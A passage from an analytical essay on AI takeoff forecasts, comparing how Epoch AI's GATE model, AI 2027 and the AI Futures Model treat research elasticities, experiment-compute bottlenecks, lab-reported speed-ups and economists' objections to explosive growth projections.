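(λ/φ) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

Both responses are elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity changes with another. If their product is 1, research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, and the condition is again that λ exceeds φ. If better software makes AI only slightly more useful for research, the ratio of λ to φ has to be much higher.

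To estimate the last term, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each AI system. A system's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of its compute. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to be worth about 15% more research effort if λ/φ is about 1, or about 12% more at GATE's ratio of 1.25.

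A rough calculation from the past two years of AI progress puts the actual value below the 15% threshold. But there is almost no direct evidence, because studies of how much AI helps researchers don't report capability improvements in a form that fits the equation. The paper also notes that labour is only part of research, so making people faster at their tasks raises research output by a smaller proportion.

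This result describes AI that assists researchers. It would be evidence against a claim that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, but AI 2027's takeoff starts with a superhuman coder, and by then research effort could respond much more strongly to AI capability. For GATE, the result is a reason not to assume that 0.4 already applies while people still do much of the research.

In a July 2026 report collected in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell raises a different doubt about the 0.4. He argues that millions of AI researchers might be unable to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results well enough to keep speeding up progress. With a constant exponent of 0.4, multiplying the number of researchers by a million would always make progress about 250 times as fast. If Trammell is right, the exponent falls as the number of researchers grows, and an estimate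 from a chess program is weak evidence of its value for a million AI researchers.

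## How far a shortage of compute slows automated research

Even a million automated researchers who coordinate perfectly need compute to test their ideas. This experiment compute is separate from the compute that trains and runs finished systems, and copying the researchers does not add to it. If it stays fixed while the research workforce grows a millionfold, a company might do 250,000 times as much research or less than six times as much, depending on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

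### Combining workers and experiments

Economists often describe a process with two inputs by a function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this function to AI research:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Both start at 1, so L = 100 means 100 times the present labour. The weight γ sets how much compute matters at the starting point. The substitution parameter ρ measures how far an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Labour and compute are substitutes when ρ is positive and complements when it is negative, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can do. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

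Suppose both inputs have equal weight, compute stays at 1 and labour rises to a million. With strong substitution, at ρ = 0.5, research effort is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000)² ≈ 250,000

With weak substitution, at ρ = −0.4, it is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.004)^(−2.5) ≈ 5.6

With a negative ρ, the labour term shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so the compute term sets a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ), which is 5.7 here.

| ρ | σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
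|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 250,000 | No ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | 6.7 | 43 | 88 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The value of −0.4 comes from American manufacturing. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the objection that if workers and machines are complements in factories, with an elasticity of about 0.7, researchers and experiments may be too. Software progress could then become at most about six times faster.

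That ceiling also depends on compute's weight. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's weight equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If compute made up the rest, its weight would be about two thirds and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would be only 2.8, compared with 56 if its weight were a fifth.

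Progress can also speed up by less than research effort increases, because some work is duplicated. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising effort to a power of at most 1. With a power of 0.4, GATE's exponent for researchers, a ceiling of 5.7 on effort becomes a ceiling of 2 on the speed of progress.

### What AI 2027 and GATE assume

AI 2027's takeoff forecast includes the shortage of compute in its progress multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a staff working 30 times as fast would do research only 7 times as fast. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.17 if labour and compute have equal weights, or a ρ of 0 if labour has a weight of 57%. In both cases research speed has no ceiling, so the forecast assumes much easier substitution than the manufacturing figure would suggest.

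A ceiling of six would allow the superhuman coder's fivefold multiplier. It would rule out the later multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 if they came from more labour alone, but they depend largely on better research taste. The ceiling does not directly apply to taste because the formula counts only the quantity of labour.

*GATE* divides compute between training AI and running it, with no share for experiments. Greenblatt notes this in his review for Epoch AI, and thinks companies use more compute for research than for either training or running AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that supports the comparison with training. It estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

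GATE's planner never has to choose between a larger training run and more experiments, and a shortage of chips cannot slow research it has paid for. The low research exponent partly makes up for this. At the default of 0.14, a million times the research spending makes software progress only about seven times as fast, which is close to the result with ρ = −0.4. But the planner cannot relieve this limit by buying chips for experiments, as a real company could.

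### How the AI Futures Model treats experiments

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, represents coding labour, experiment compute and research taste separately. It gives fixed shares of a company's compute to training, experiments and automated coders. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company gets through, by a function like the one above with a ρ of about −0.155. Research taste then multiplies the result:

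research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

A shortage of chips can therefore limit throughput without limiting research effort. That limit is very uncertain: the model's 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

The model has three stages:

- **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. To date it, the model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.
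- **Automating research taste.** This stage ends when AI chooses experiments and learns from them as well as the company's best researcher. It goes faster if automated coding speeds up research a lot, which depends on how scarce experiment compute is. It also depends on how good the automated coder's taste already is and how quickly that taste improves.
- **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does all the research, and the stage ends near the limits of intelligence. In some simulations AI reaches superintelligence within months. In others progress fizzles out until the company gets more compute.

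Better coding matters less and less in the last stage because the company runs short of compute for experiments. A fast takeoff therefore usually needs what AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last. This happens if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

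With AI 2027's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only taste improved. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would take about ten months at the old ratio and six and a half years at the new one. Growth in chips and better coding would shorten the longer period. AI Futures Project finds that doublings speed up in 38% of its simulations, and that in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

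With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. The median simulation takes about five years. Lifland himself expects a faster takeoff and puts the two chances at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo considers the model the best existing one of the process, but he trusts its takeoff speeds less than its dates.

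Takeoff is slower in the new model than in AI 2027's, mainly because AI's research taste improves more slowly. AI Futures Project estimated that rate of improvement from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. But very slow takeoffs are also less likely in the new model, because the company's compute keeps growing.

Experiment compute has a clearer effect on the date of the superhuman coder. With median settings, one of AI 2027's two timelines models put that milestone in January 2027, and the new model puts it in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the delay to including experiment compute. It attributes about two years to AI's help having less effect before that milestone, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to other changes in the settings.

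### The 2026 updates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, not every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the update changed the expected date of the takeoff much more than its length.

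The August update added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which AI Futures Project prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. This method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in the spring of 2028.

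Both methods gave dates close to the one from time horizons, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. The agreement is limited support because all three methods depend on the forecasters' guesses about what level counts as an automated coder, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views.

The August update also simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms, a step the earlier version left out. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, which pushes toward a faster takeoff. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster for this update, worries about other steps that have to happen one after another.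 He gives a 25% chance that they stretch the time from the automated coder to expert-level AI to at least six months.

### Estimates from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution from how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. Companies should have started using far more compute per researcher if compute can easily replace labour, but the ratio should have changed much less if the two have to be used together. Assuming each company minimises its costs, the elasticity is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

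An estimate based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek puts the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that the two are strong substitutes. Staff numbers came from a business database, compute prices from chip rental costs, and wages from financial statements, job postings and similar sources.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without more experiments does not speed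 up research.

| Sample or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Allowing for other influences on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The near-frontier results look consistent, but they depend on a crude assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also means that the regression explains experiment compute partly by training compute, from which they calculated it. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true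 ratio has changed a lot.

The raw-compute results vary more than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1 and would make compute and labour mild complements rather than substitutes.

In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a lasting explosion on fixed compute unless new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. But an elasticity of 0.89 could still allow a fast takeoff, because with equal weights, research effort could rise about 300-fold before reaching its ceiling. How far the elasticity is below 1 therefore matters more for a takeoff than whether it is below 1.

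In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill conceded that the cost assumption may be wrong too. A company that hires very quickly pays extra, and one that buys many chips may get a discount. In either case, the company's mix of staff and chips may be weak evidence of how well one can replace the other.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies published several self-reported figures in 2026 on how much AI speeds up their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects most of them, and AI Futures Project adds the earlier Anthropic survey.

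| Company | Measure | Self-reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own speed-up | 1.25 times in September 2025; about 4 times in spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude makes better research decisions than human researchers | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026; 50% for models released in 2025 |
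| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs AI coders internally | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

Anthropic's two surveys are not fully comparable, because the first drew on 30 of its heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A METR study that measured the gains found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thinks those figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

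With equal weights and fixed compute, a true fourfold speed-up of researchers would give only 1.8 times the research effort at ρ = −0.4 and 2.25 times at ρ = 0.5. These results are so close that even a perfect measurement of today's speed-up would do little to locate any ceiling on research effort. Labour has to grow much more before strong and weak substitution produce clearly different results.

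Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to check whether progress already sustains its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no speed-up when the older model was released and a fourfold speed-up when the newer one was, each point corresponds to about 9% more research productivity, below the 15% they estimate self-sustaining acceleration requires. This calculation assumes that research speeds up as much as researchers do. If labour had only half the weight, the figure would fall to about 4%. They expect the figure to rise as AI becomes more useful for research.

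OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret because it gives the growth of a share but not its size. Still, a company would be unlikely to keep moving research compute to AI coders if it had too little left to test their code, so the growth is weak evidence that experiment compute was not yet a severe limit on OpenAI's coding.

### Whether compute sets a binding limit

The best reason to expect a binding limit is that some ideas work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. Small experiments may therefore miss the improvements that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

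capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains with more compute. AI 2027's takeoff holds training compute fixed, so such a limit could stop it even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they wanted.

But the past may be a poor guide, because companies whose compute was growing several-fold a year had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and nobody has tested what a large research effort on fixed compute would produce.

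Better algorithms could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train an AI of a given ability, it may let a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill considers this assumption reasonable, but he notes that the gain disappears if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because the company would then use the freed compute to make each experiment bigger. The company might avoid this by not enlarging its best model for a while, an option Whitfill says he needs to think about more.

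Automated researchers might also learn more from small experiments than people do. Whitfill and Wu's formula includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from such experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Their conclusions don't change if this factor stays constant, but a shortage of compute would slow research less if AI became steadily better at extrapolating.

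*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed. According to the paper, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) also recognises experiment compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

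A shortage of compute is most likely to reduce the value of extra coding labour, because code that nobody can test is of little use. The company would then have to rely on better research taste, which is the most speculative part of AI 2027's forecast.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some research teams more labour or more compute and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers might not narrow down ρ much. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and 46% at ρ = 0.5, a difference too small for a manager to judge reliably. An experiment that gave some teams 100 times as much AI labour would be far more informative, because research effort would rise fourfold at ρ = −0.4 and thirtyfold at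 ρ = 0.5.

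## Why output explodes in GATE

In GATE, a shortage of human workers slows production, although a lack of experiments never slows research. The model combines the economy's tasks using the same kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu use for researchers and compute, so the tasks that only people can do limit the value of everything AI does. Growth still becomes explosive before AI can do every task.

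### From tasks to output

World output in GATE depends on labour and capital:

output = A × (effective labour)^0.65 × capital^0.35

Capital here means buildings, machinery and other equipment apart from AI hardware, worth about $450 trillion at the start of 2025. Capital has an exponent of 0.35, so doubling it raises output by only 27%. A is general productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. GATE holds A constant, so all growth must come from more labour or more capital. Users can add a third input in fixed supply, such as land, but its default weight is zero.

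Effective labour combines the work on every task:

effective labour = [average over all tasks of (workers on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

"Workers" means people plus digital workers for tasks that AI can do, and only people for the rest. The substitution parameter ρ now describes how much extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. It is always negative in GATE, which makes tasks complements. A hospital with unlimited help with its paperwork could treat more patients, but the number of nurses would soon limit how many. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending.

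The default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Epoch AI based this elasticity on published estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy. Such estimates normally measure how readily businesses replace labour with capital, so they are only a rough guide to how well one task can substitute for another.

### What automating a third of tasks is worth

Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks, the supply of digital workers for those tasks is unlimited, and capital stays fixed. A number raised to a negative power approaches zero as the number grows, so the automated tasks drop out of the formula and only the people doing the remaining tasks matter.

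If workers stay in their old tasks, output rises by a factor of

[1 / (1 − f)]^(0.65/0.65) = 1 / (1 − f)

The exponent is 1 only because labour's exponent and the default ρ happen to be the same size. With an exponent of 1, automating a third of tasks multiplies output by 1.5. The people who used to do those tasks add nothing to output, because AI already does as much of that work as is useful.

If those people move to the remaining tasks, each of these gets 1/(1 − f) times as many workers. Effective labour rises by that factor again, and output rises by

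[1 / (1 − f)]^1.65

This gives 1.95 when AI has automated a third of tasks. The benefit of moving is larger when fewer tasks remain, because the whole workforce can then concentrate on the few things that hold output back:

| Share of tasks automated | Workers stay put | Workers move | Workers move and capital grows in proportion to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 1.95 times | 2.8 times |
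| Half | 2 times | 3.1 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times | 345 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2,000 times | 120,000 times |

These figures compare an economy with some automation to one with none. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated, so the gains from 2025 onward are somewhat smaller. Raising the automated share from 10% to a third multiplies output by 1.35 if workers stay put and by 1.64 if they move.

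In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, unlimited labour on a third of tasks raises effective labour 2.25-fold when ρ is −0.5. The documentation gives this figure as the rise in output, but output would rise only 1.7-fold with capital fixed. It would rise 2.25-fold only after capital had grown by the same factor.

Stronger complementarity between tasks makes the gains much smaller. At ρ = −5, the lowest value Epoch AI allows, automating 90% of tasks raises output by only 35% if workers stay in their original tasks, but still raises it sixfold if they move to other tasks. When tasks are this hard to substitute for one another, almost all of the benefit comes from freeing people to do other work.

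By default, GATE lets workers switch tasks instantly. The alternative setting ties each worker to one task for life. The choice makes more than a fourfold difference at 90% automation but none at full automation, because digital workers can then do every task and it no longer matters where people work. If the economy passes quickly from 90% to 100%, the setting matters for only a few years, which may explain why *GATE* describes its effects on the path of output growth as typically modest.

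The assumption about capital is more doubtful. A 45-fold increase with capital fixed means getting 45 times the output from the same buildings, roads and machines. GATE's production function allows this because its elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 1, so adding labour can raise output without limit. If labour and capital were as hard to substitute for each other as tasks are (ρ = −0.65), with capital's weight at 0.35, even unlimited labour could raise output at most fivefold until capital grew. *GATE* lists stronger complementarity between labour and capital among the bottlenecks that a later version might include.

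### Labour that investment can increase

In an ordinary economy, investment can increase capital but not the number of workers. If capital grows tenfold and the workforce stays the same, GATE's production function multiplies output by only 2.2. Maintaining ten times the capital costs ten times as much, so eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital and growth stops. Real economies keep growing because general productivity rises, a factor GATE leaves out.

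Digital workers remove this limit. Buying chips adds workers, just as buying machines adds capital. Once AI can do everything, a tenfold increase in both capital and digital workers raises output tenfold, which pays for ten times the maintenance and investment. Economists call this an AK economy, after the equation output = A × K, in which K is everything that investment can build up. Growth then continues as long as the planner keeps investing enough.

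Better chips and algorithms speed up growth further because each dollar buys more digital workers. If the number of digital workers doubled in a year after full automation, with capital fixed, output would rise by 57%. The human workforce grows by 0.25% a year in GATE, which alone raises output by less than 0.2%.

Golub finds the idea of accumulating labour somewhat misleading. An instance of an AI model runs only while someone needs it, so the things that build up are algorithms and hardware. *GATE* calls the idea a metaphor. Epoch AI chose it partly because it is easier to analyse, and partly to emphasise that AI, unlike earlier machines, may eventually replace people at every task. According to the paper, a model in which AI labour gradually became more substitutable for human labour would produce similar predictions.

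### Growth above 20%, and what ends it

Before full automation, most of the growth comes from AI taking over further tasks. If training compute kept growing at the trend Epoch AI cites, the share of tasks AI can do would rise by about 7.6 percentage points a year. With unlimited digital workers and fixed capital, the production function then gives these growth rates:

| Share of tasks automated at the start of the year | Growth if workers move | Growth if workers stay put |
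|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 9% |
| 30% | 21% | 12% |
| 50% | 31% | 18% |
| 70% | 62% | 34% |

Growth speeds up even though automation proceeds at a constant pace, because each step removes a larger share of the remaining tasks. Automating another 7.6 percentage points of tasks removes about a ninth of what is left when 70% remain, and a quarter when 30% remain.

These results are close to those of the full simulation. Potlogea and Ho find that growth may exceed 20% a year when 30% of tasks are automated, and that it passes 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of tasks. The match is partly luck, because compute does not grow at a constant rate in the simulation and newly automated tasks can take a lot of compute to run. But it does show that a steady rise in the automated share is enough to produce such growth in GATE, provided that AI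 starts doing each task as soon as it can and people move to other tasks at once.

Once every task is automated, automation brings no further gains, and output depends on how fast the planner can add capital and digital workers. GATE eventually limits the digital workers through ceilings on chip and software efficiency and a limit on the heat from computing. Epoch AI assumes that computing can use at most 1% of the energy the Earth radiates in a year. This allows about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year at the best efficiency it considers possible for today's kind of chip.

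Near that limit, extra chips add less and less usable compute, so labour becomes a fixed input again. More capital then brings diminishing returns, as in an ordinary economy. Growth slows, but by then output is enormous. With software at its ceiling, the maximum compute could run more than 500 million digital workers per human worker, even if all of them did the hardest task.

A user can make growth slow sooner by giving land some weight. At the highest weight GATE allows, 0.3, doubling both labour and capital raises output by 62% instead of doubling it.

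### The default path and Epoch AI's tests

With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho confirm this figure but say it is extremely unlikely to be correct.

Growth takes off this early because the planner can use the whole world's compute for a single training run. At the usual pace of growth, the largest run would take nearly five years to reach the size at which the share of automated tasks starts to rise. But GATE's starting stock of compute can perform almost that many operations in a year, and the planner expands it several-fold in the first year, so a run of that size is possible almost immediately. In reality, competing companies own the chips and use many of them for other things. Epoch AI defends the single run in its documentation by arguing that a handful of runs at large labs already account for most training compute.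 The approximation may be fair over decades, but it has a large effect on a forecast about 2027.

Potlogea and Ho tried several ways to slow growth in the model. Making tasks much harder to substitute usually did not prevent a large acceleration within the first five years. They then switched on three optional additions together: the research wedge, a planner who is unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot change tasks. Growth was 12% a year at 40% automation, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century, but it still became explosive around full automation.

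The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tested the interactive version in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast *Justified Posteriors* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025). Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap setting from 55% to 40%, so that automation starts later and then proceeds faster. This moved the first year of huge growth from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings that the website accepted and still got 10% world growth in 2030. He objects that such a model should be able to produce a future with no takeoff, even for someone who considers a takeoff likely.

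GATE can do this if the user rules out full automation, but not through the settings Benzell describes. If AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, the production function implies that output would rise by about 50% in total from 2025 onward with capital fixed, and growth would then fade. If the maximum were 80%, output would rise about twelvefold. GATE therefore reliably produces an explosion only if AI can eventually do most of the economy's work, which is an assumption of the model rather than a result.

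### Comparison with the actual economy

World output grew by about 3% in 2025, close to its recent average. Growth of 23% in 2027 would require the rate to rise about sevenfold in two years. It would also add more than $25 trillion of output in one year, nearly as much as the United States produces annually.

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth that fast at about one in a thousand, and reading *GATE* barely changed their minds. Benzell joked that the easiest way to get there would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026 and then rebuild it. He also pointed out that the growth rate is an average over the whole economy, including people who mine ore by hand in Africa and millions of low-paid cleaners in India. Their output would also have to rise sharply unless other sectors grew even faster.

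Benzell also tried to imagine how 23% growth could happen. He supposed that AI able to do any non-physical task arrived at once and could take over remote work, about a quarter of all work, without new equipment. Businesses would then have to automate practically all of this work within two years. Under GATE's production function, that would raise output by a third if the displaced workers found nothing else to do and by 60% if they moved to other tasks, so 23% growth is just about possible. The difficulty is that millions of businesses would have to reorganise that quickly.

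GATE has no variable for how many businesses have adopted AI. Its measure of automation is the number of tasks AI can do, and the planner puts AI to work as soon as that is worth the compute. So data on business adoption can't be used to test GATE's automation figures directly, but slow adoption would explain why a given level of AI ability produces much less growth than GATE predicts.

According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE's early figures for growth and investment can also be far from the observed ones, because the simulation solves for the best possible plan. The further work listed in Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* includes calibrating GATE with real-world data and adjusting its equations and parameters until its predictions are realistic.

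Other scenarios for rapid change have much slower growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, names both GATE and AI 2027 as points of comparison. In its "extreme" case, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. GATE's default path produces most of that gain in 2027 alone.

### Economists' objections and Epoch AI's replies

Benzell objects to GATE's use of a single substitution parameter for all tasks. It makes trimming hedges and driving buses exactly as hard to substitute for each other as any other pair of tasks, and he has no idea how anyone would estimate it. Fradkin replies that macroeconomists make assumptions like this all the time, but he agrees that getting it right matters more than usual here. Benzell advises users to choose a strongly negative value, because a minority of irreplaceable tasks will hold the economy back even if most tasks are easy to substitute.

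Golub is more concerned that ρ never changes. An AI that does routine work today may make experienced staff more valuable, while a later version may manage or replace them. He thinks GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed between sectors. *GATE* acknowledges that the real pattern is much richer and will probably change. Potlogea and Ho's tests don't settle this, because they change ρ for the whole economy at once and then keep it fixed.

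GATE also leaves out the creation of new tasks. Golub's example is that people may be needed for trials of drugs that AI has developed. If the economy keeps creating work of this sort, the share of tasks that AI can do may rise slowly or even fall, while in GATE it can only rise. *GATE* notes that some commentators expect new tasks to prevent full automation.

Automating physical work may take a long time. Benzell argues that full automation would mean replacing nearly all of today's equipment with a different kind, whereas GATE treats all capital other than chips as interchangeable. Fradkin compares this with the switch to electric cars, which after many years still make up only part of the world's cars, and thinks building robots in huge numbers could be just as slow. In its announcement of the model, *GATE*, Epoch AI concedes that leaving out robots leads to some unrealistic predictions.

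Law and politics could also slow adoption. Benzell wants a setting for policies, such as occupational licensing and safety checks, that would change how much automation a given amount of compute brings. *GATE* suggests that later versions could include rules that keep AI out of certain jobs, such as lawyer or judge. In the current version, users can only approximate such rules by limiting the share of all tasks that AI can do.

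Demand matters because people may not want 45 times as much of everything. GATE has a single output, which people either consume or invest. In a model with separate goods, those made by AI would become cheap, and people would spend more of their income on whatever remained scarce, such as personal care or a house by the sea. Measured growth would then depend increasingly on goods and services whose output grows slowly. *GATE* acknowledges that treating goods separately could strengthen these Baumol effects. The model's optional land input doesn't capture this problem, because the production function gives land a fixed share of income however scarce it becomes. Benzell suggests making land a strong complement to everything else, so that its share can rise.

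Benzell objects most strongly to the way GATE determines saving. In the model, a single household decides for the whole world, though AI would move an enormous amount of income from workers to the owners of capital. Investment would then depend on whether those owners save more or less than workers do. People who expect to be rich soon may also spend more now, an effect that GATE includes but that Benzell suspects it underestimates. Governments also influence saving by running larger or smaller deficits. Benzell had already advised Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate, so that they could see how much of the explosion in output depends on it.

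Leaving out productivity growth, on the other hand, makes GATE's growth too slow. Benzell notes that AI may be most useful for improving processes that are already automated, such as deciding when to heat a building, and GATE leaves out these gains. *GATE* says the omission may make its estimates too conservative. Epoch AI left productivity growth out partly because, with many settings, it would make output infinite in finite time, which makes the planner's problem very hard to solve.

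Potlogea and Ho answer that economists think GATE leaves out too many obstacles, while some AI researchers think it is far too conservative. They also worry that adding one obstacle after another would amount to choosing the result in advance. They consider it overconfident to be nearly certain either way about an explosion, for example by giving a probability below 1% or above 99% that growth will exceed 30% in some year this century.

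This is a reasonable defence against the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but a much weaker one against the objections about speed. None of the three additions tested creates a delay between AI becoming able to do a task and starting to do it, which is the kind of delay Fradkin, Benzell and other sceptics mainly have in mind. Building robots, getting permits and reorganising businesses could each postpone rapid growth by years without preventing it.

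Measurement problems could further delay the explosion's appearance in GDP statistics. Fradkin points out that businesses adopting a new technology often spend years on training and new procedures that don't show up in output until later. He thinks this may already be happening with AI. GDP also misses many improvements in quality, so people could benefit from better digital services long before the statistics recorded the gains.

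### The economy in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast has no figure for output, so the team describes what happens to the economy only in the AI 2027 scenario. Most of the economic change in that scenario comes after superintelligence.

In the months before the takeoff, according to published notes on *AI 2027*, business gurus tell job seekers that familiarity with AI is the most important skill they can list. Many people fear for their jobs, and 10,000 protest against AI in Washington. The 2027 chapters are mainly about research, espionage and politics. A chapter called "The AI Economy" comes only in 2028, after superintelligence has arrived. Later, people realise that they are obsolete, and only a few niche industries still trade with a robot economy. In a different ending, summarised on the *AI 2027* website, a committee of company leaders and officials controls the superintelligence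 and releases it to the public, and rapid growth and prosperity follow.

GATE's production function helps explain why a year of extreme progress in AI might hardly affect output. Only 50,000 of GATE's 3.6 billion workers are AI researchers. If the function weights their tasks by their share of the workforce, giving those tasks unlimited digital workers and moving the researchers to other jobs would raise world output by about 0.002%, or $2.5 billion. Automating AI research therefore adds almost nothing to output until the resulting AI starts doing other work.

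That takes time, and the median takeoff is over before anyone could build a new chip factory. The company also has to choose between running AI researchers and serving customers. If it believes a much better AI is months away, it has a strong reason to use its chips for research and sell less.

In GATE, software cannot advance far ahead of the economy because economic output funds research. Potlogea and Ho note that software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% in that year, a condition that does not apply to the company in AI 2027.

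Output growth could not stay modest for long in AI 2027's world, because superintelligence would be far better than people at designing robots, planning factories and persuading customers to buy. If superintelligence existed at the end of 2027 and the world economy were still growing at 3% in 2030, either the AI would be much less capable than AI 2027 describes, or governments or its owners would be keeping it out of the economy.

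## How much of the disagreement is structure and how much is parameters

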